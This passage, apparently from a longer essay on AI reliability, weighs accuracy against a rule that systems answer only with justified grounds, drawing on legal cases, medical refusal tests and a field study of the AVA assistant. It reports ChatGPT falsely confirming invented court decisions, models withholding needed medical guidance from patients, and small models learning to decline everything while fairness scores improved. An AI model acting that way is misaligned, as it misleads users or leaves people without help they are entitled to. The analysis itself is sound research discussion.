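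The American case *Mata v. Avianca* shows what the first condition adds to an accuracy test. Two lawyers filed a document citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When others questioned whether the decisions existed, one of the lawyers began to doubt them too and asked ChatGPT, which said they were real. The court sanctioned both lawyers and their firm. A test that scored only first answers would have counted the invented decisions as errors but missed the false confirmation.

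The framework also treats an unjustified refusal as a failure. IatroBench, a set of 60 medical scenarios, tested whether six leading models withheld help that patients needed. In 22 scenarios, five models received the same clinical facts from either a patient or a doctor asking about a patient, and they gave the doctor more complete guidance. In one example, a psychiatrist received detailed instructions for safely reducing a drug, while a patient with the same problem was told only to seek professional help. A language model acting as judge found no harm in 73% of the responses that a physician had rated as harmful for withholding help. A developer relying on that judge would have mistaken those responses for caution.

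There can be good reasons to answer a doctor differently than a layperson, since a doctor can monitor the patient and prescribe something else. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt accept this if the system is open about the difference and the difference is justified. But the scenarios describe people who can't get ordinary care or whom it has already failed, so a referral leaves them without help.

The framework's main weakness is that it doesn't set the thresholds. It is presented as a statement of principle, and deciding what counts as adequate will take judgement and testing in each setting. The hospital could use it to conclude that the general model fails on access, but not to decide whether five fewer wrong doses would justify using the model anyway. It also doesn't settle what a remote clinic should do when the only available system fails one condition and the alternative is no advice.

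Their design suggestion, which they call **calibrated friction**, is more definite. The interface should make an answer harder to accept as the risk of relying on it grows, for example by asking the doctor to open the source before she confirms a dose. The amount of friction should depend on signals such as the quality of the retrieved documents or how well they agree, not on the model's stated confidence. A hospital could let the assistant answer questions about forms freely and apply the authority rule in full only to doses.

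### Must a system that always answers fabricate?

Thomas Gessler defends one part of the authority rule, the ability to abstain. He argues that a system that has to answer every question will sometimes have no justified answer and no way to represent this, so it will turn its uncertainty into fluent, plausible text. On this view, hallucination is the expected result of forcing an answer, not a technical defect. Explaining the answer afterwards doesn't help, because the explanation comes too late to establish whether the system should have answered. Gessler therefore thinks we should ask when a system may answer before we ask how to make it hallucinate less.

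The central step is sound, as the unseen birthday case showed, but it doesn't follow that forced answers cause all hallucinations. The system that answered with the misprinted "36 mg" was free to abstain but had no reason to, and its answer was false. Having the option to abstain also doesn't ensure that a system will use it. The ten models in Wang and colleagues' experiment could reply "ABSTAIN" but mostly answered anyway. The argument shows that an option to abstain is necessary, but not how to get a system to use it at the right times.

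A system can also abstain badly. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) studied small models trained to imitate larger ones on tasks that allow a model to decline to choose. A small model may lose the larger model's refusals on questions that the evidence doesn't settle. It may also move those refusals to other questions while declining at the same overall rate, a change that an overall score can't detect. Or it may learn to decline whenever it can, which happened every time the study tried to repair a model by adding refusals to its training. The fairness scores improved, so a buyer who looked only at them would think the product had become safer, but the model left blank the fields it was supposed to fill in.

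The authority rule therefore needs its own test. A hospital should check that the assistant abstains when the guideline is hidden and still answers when it is present. Good general accuracy can't replace this test. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt cite MetaMedQA, a medical test in which models that scored well on standard questions didn't reliably identify when none of the options was correct.

### A field study of refusals

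AVA, an assistant for people who work on development policy, comes close to meeting the authority rule. It answers only from a library of World Bank reports and links each claim to a page. A separate model measures the share of claims in each draft that have direct support and how far the sources agree. If either measure falls below a fixed threshold, or the evidence is too thin, AVA replies that it doesn't know, explains why and suggests other questions.

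*Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026) reports on AVA's use by more than 2,200 people in 116 countries. Several of the researchers work at the World Bank, so they were partly studying their own product. With a library of about 50 reports, AVA at first declined between 40% and 70% of queries. In July 2025 the team expanded the library to more than 4,000 reports, and the rate dropped below 10% and stayed there. The threshold had not changed, so AVA answered more queries because it had more evidence.

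This is encouraging for the authority rule, because it suggests that a high refusal rate can be temporary while a system is being built. World Bank reports are a favourable case, though, because the institution had thousands of suitable documents ready to add. A hospital that finds no guideline for a rare disease may have nothing to add.

The team also interviewed 20 users. Most welcomed the refusals, especially for important work. One said "I don't know" was "half of the answer" because it pointed to a gap in the research, and others took it as a cue to rephrase the question. Two saw it as a limitation of the system, and one of them said he would go to Google if the system kept refusing. Another user found the wording rude and would have preferred a suggestion such as "do you mean?"

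Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt later summarised the study more dramatically, writing that early users took refusals as a sign of limited ability and that users came to see them as a sign of reliability once the library had grown. The first claim is plausible, since repeated refusals led some users in the original study to switch tools. But the interviews are clearer evidence of disagreement among 20 people than of a change over time.

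The study's other results would not settle the matter for a supporter of the accuracy rule, because none of them shows whether AVA makes fewer errors than the chatbot its users would otherwise have consulted. Of 118 users surveyed at the end, 82% agreed that AVA's answers were accurate and trustworthy, but this measures trust, not accuracy. Interviewees had found no mismatches between claims and sources, but they mostly checked only claims that were surprising or contained numbers. The team had offered access to a random group and kept the rest on a waiting list, and the two groups reported no significant difference in time saved. People who returned for several sessions reported saving more time than those who used AVA once, but they may have returned because AVA suited their work.

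*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) reports that a system that sometimes abstains can make people who consider themselves experts more receptive to its advice, and other people less receptive. The paper therefore recommends abstention for confident, experienced users and consistent advice for those who depend on guidance. Under the authority rule, these priorities are wrong, because people who depend on guidance are the least able to recognise an unfounded answer and so have the most to gain from a system that withholds it. If refusals put them off, a better remedy would be to refer them to someone who can help.

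### What courts, regulators and companies do

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's false answer is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. It also linked to a page on the airline's website that ruled out requests made after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the reduction, but Air Canada refused.

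Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for its chatbot's answers. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. It held that a company must take reasonable care to make its statements accurate and not misleading, and that Air Canada had not done so. The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on its website. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. It awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

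The decision mostly follows the authority rule. The tribunal held Air Canada responsible without asking how often its chatbot was right. Even if Air Canada had shown that the chatbot made fewer mistakes than its telephone staff, it would still have had to explain this one. But the standard was reasonable care, so a company that had checked its chatbot thoroughly might have escaped liability for a rare error. The authority rule would also have prevented the problem, because a chatbot that stated only what the linked page supported could not have told Moffatt to apply after travelling.

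European regulators talk mostly about accuracy. Li, Yi and Chen (2025) argue in *Beyond Accuracy* that it is central to the EU's AI Act, data protection law and rules for online platforms. In their view, the United States has a looser mix of consumer protection, competition law and industry-specific rules, which is more flexible but offers no coherent protection against hallucination.

In these laws, however, "accuracy" means more than a low error rate. When a Norwegian man asked ChatGPT what it knew about him, it invented a story that he had murdered his children. His complaint concerns that one statement, and the duty to keep personal data accurate applies to it even if most of ChatGPT's statements about people are true. Sweden's data protection authority also includes retrieval, confidence thresholds and human review among its measures for accuracy. Retrieval gives an answer a basis, confidence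 thresholds let the system abstain, and human review makes someone answerable. For systems it classes as high-risk, the AI Act will require an appropriate level of accuracy, as well as records, information about the system's limits and human oversight.

Li and colleagues warn of an **accuracy paradox**, in which a more accurate system does more harm because people stop checking it. Whether this happens depends on how far the error rate falls and how many of the remaining errors users still catch. If a system is wrong 10% of the time and its users catch 60% of the errors, 4% of its answers mislead them. If a newer version is wrong 5% of the time but users catch only 10% of the errors, 4.5% mislead them. If they caught 30%, only 3.5% would mislead them, an improvement on the original. This risk is another reason to test a system together with the people who use it, but not a reason to prefer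 a less accurate one.

Companies also publish rules about what their systems may answer. Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues report that OpenAI's guidelines of October 2025 bar ChatGPT from making recommendations in fields such as law and medicine, but that it still answers such questions with a brief disclaimer. If so, the guidelines set the kind of boundary the authority rule requires, but ChatGPT doesn't observe it. A disclaimer doesn't provide the missing basis for answering, and it may shift responsibility to the user more than it informs her.

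Marchal and colleagues suggest that society will need new ways of giving AI systems credentials. Licences for human professionals already combine the two rules. A pharmacist has to pass examinations, which test her accuracy. Her licence then limits what she may do, and she can lose it for serious misconduct. A licence for an AI system could work similarly, but the system would need testing more often than a pharmacist, because a developer can replace the model behind an assistant overnight and the old test results may not apply to the new model.
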